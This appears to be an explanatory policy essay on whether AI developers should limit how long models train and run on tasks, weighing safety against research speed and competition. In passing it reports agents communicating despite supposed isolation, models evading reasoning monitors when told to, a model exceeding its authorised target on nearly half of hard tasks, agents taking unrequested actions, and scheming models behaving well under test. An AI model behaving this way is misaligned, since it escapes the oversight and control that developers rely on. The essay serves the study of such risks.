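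Another Anthropic test resembles asking a short-episode model what to do next. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and showed models only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. Mythos Preview's was judged better 64% of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

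A stuck integrator might therefore benefit from a second opinion, even from a model that sees the project once and keeps no record of it. She should not replace her own judgement with it, because she can't always tell beforehand whether she is making a mistake. The models also had the full record of the session, which may contain much more than she would put in a short note.

OpenAI's figures show how quickly a laboratory can come to depend on agents. The share of its research computing used for internal coding agents and similar work grew 100-fold in six months. The median researcher produced more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI says these figures alone do not measure research progress, but they do show how many habits and tools its researchers would have to change if the company shortened their agents' runs.

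### What the public knows about training

Developers publish much less about how they train models for long work. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra specifically for professional environments, to help it carry out multi-step workflows. The company trained an earlier model on tasks meant to improve its work in Codex, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Makes Coding Leap With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max Launch*. Neither description specifies how long the training tasks lasted or whether later results changed the reward for earlier actions.

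Two articles on model launches, *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* and *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, report that OpenAI and Anthropic did not disclose their training methods. The best public evidence comes from Cursor, which rewards its coding model for a whole chain of work, and from Rohin Shah's estimate that developers train over a week or a month at most. The leading models have probably trained on episodes lasting hours or longer, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

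Limiting such a model to one-hour runs would not remove any long-range goal it had learned in training. The limit would give the model less time to act before someone looked at the result, but only if the runs stayed separate. A developer can't assume they would, because METR found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another during an evaluation in July 2026.

Short tasks may also make it harder to learn from a model's written reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's when both were instructed to evade monitoring in tests. The company attributes this to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Astra still seemed to have difficulty hiding the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. An integrator who divides a project into simple pieces can check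 each result more easily but may learn less about why the model produced it.

### Three ways to limit episodes

A developer could adopt all of the restriction or only part of it:

| Option | Main cost | What it secures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a separate model on short episodes and use it only for short tasks | A second round of post-training and testing, as well as slower research | Training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about later events | The model may acquire long-range goals anyway |
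| Train a model on long episodes but use it only for short tasks | Slower research | The model has less time to act before a person reviews its work | Any long-range goal from training remains |
| Limit episodes only in the most sensitive research | Slower work in a few areas | People keep closer control over how new models are trained and tested | Agents with long runs can still affect those areas indirectly |

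A separate model gives the most protection. Both versions could start from the same model, so the developer would not have to repeat the expensive text-prediction stage. Developers already commonly sell several versions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as best for the hardest projects and Sol as best for everyday work. Many everyday users would hardly notice if their version had been trained only on short tasks.

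The Luna case suggests that preparing a second version need not take much staff time, since an agent can adapt existing settings. But settings that worked for long tasks might not suit short ones, and the developer would have to repeat the work and the safety tests for each new generation. A model trained on short episodes might also pick up some habits of a model trained on long tasks if it learned from examples that model wrote. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on material that other models had generated.

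This option also lowers the risk only where the new model replaces the old one. A company that sold a short-episode model to the public but kept a long-trained model for its own research would do little to reduce the risk from the model best placed to cause harm.

A laboratory could start limiting the running time of a model trained on long tasks tomorrow, because this requires no extra training. But managers who fall behind a competitor can lift that limit in an afternoon, whereas extending the training of a model trained on short episodes takes time and leaves a record.

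Of the three options, limiting only sensitive research would lose the least productivity. The limit might cover the post-training of new models, the tests used to decide whether a model is safe to release, and the software that monitors agents. Suppose such work makes up a tenth of a laboratory's research, and a one-hour limit reduces its speed to 65% of what it would be with week-long runs. If the work happens in sequence, the laboratory's research as a whole would take about 5% longer, compared with 54% longer if the same limit applied to all of it.

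The boundary between sensitive and ordinary work is hard to draw, however. The fault that Claude traced to an obscure setting came from a routine upgrade, but it affected tens of thousands of training jobs. A long-running agent that maintains ordinary software may be able to change the systems that train the next model. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track the permissions they give AI systems, which would help them check whether a limit on sensitive work still covers everything it should.

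### Whoever keeps long runs moves faster

The main argument against adopting any of these limits alone is that competitors would gain. *When AI builds itself* warns that in a general pause, whoever continues while others stop could take the lead. A limit that slows research without stopping it carries the same risk to a lesser degree.

If people must do a fifth of the work themselves, as in the earlier case, limiting AI to tasks that would take a person one day keeps 87% of the speed of week-long runs, and a one-hour limit keeps 65%. Research that takes a competitor 12 months would take the restricted laboratory 13.8 months under the one-day limit and 18.5 months under the one-hour limit. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra, so even the one-day limit could put a laboratory roughly one release behind after a year. The gap could then widen, because the competitor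 would have a better model to help with the next year's research.

A moderate advantage could be enough for nearly everyone to choose long-trained models. A company that spends heavily on computers would still want them if the advantage were only equivalent to having 50% more computing power.

A safety-minded company may also find reasons to relax its own rules. Chan and colleagues point out that a company able to oversee AI research may still skip the oversight to save money or time. It could use the time that agents save to check their work, but it could equally use that time to make the next model more capable.

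### Why a laboratory might accept some loss

Those delays probably overstate the effect on a laboratory's competitive position. Progress also depends on computing power, which the restriction doesn't reduce. If experiments are already waiting for processors, slower agents may delay them very little. A company several months ahead of its competitors could accept a one-day limit and still release its model first.

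The loss is also smaller where people cannot keep up with what agents already produce, because the extra output from longer runs would just wait for someone to read it. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck and its staff have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue. But a company may prefer to automate the reading. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code, and it estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Long runs become more valuable again as automated reviews improve.

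Long runs also have drawbacks. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues left alone for six days gradually stopped following their instructions, and neither produced a paper worth publishing. In agentic coding tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, though it rarely did so. A user who checks after an hour can undo such an action before much else depends on it.

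Developers are working to reduce these faults, which weakens this reason for accepting a limit. In one OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time on difficult or impossible tasks, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement in obedience on one kind of task, but it is weaker evidence about scheming, since a scheming model would also behave well in a test.

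Competition might keep training episodes fairly short. In the time one week-long episode takes, a developer could run 168 one-hour episodes on the same computers, each with its own reward. If longer episodes bring only small improvements, developers may settle on a moderate length because it is cheaper. But the cheapest length can change as hardware and training methods improve. A company that simply uses the cheapest length is not restricting itself, and it gets no more protection from scheming than its competitors do.

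### Rules for every developer

A rule that bound all the leading developers would remove most of the competitive disadvantage. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. A limit on episode length is less restrictive than a pause, so companies might agree to it more readily.

Such a rule could be added to either of two proposals from 2026, though neither limits episode length. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would include outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories, government power to block risky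 training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

Amodei's waiting period would delay the start of AI-assisted research without changing how long the agents could then work. The evaluators would be more useful for enforcing an episode limit, because someone has to look inside a laboratory to check whether it follows the limit.

Anthropic notes that companies can hide training runs far more easily than countries can hide missile silos. An inspector who finds a training run would still have to read the code to learn how far back in a task each reward applies. Limits on use are easier to check because the developer's logs record when each run starts and stops. But the inspector would also need to know who or what wrote the instructions for the next run, because a script can link a hundred one-hour runs into one project.
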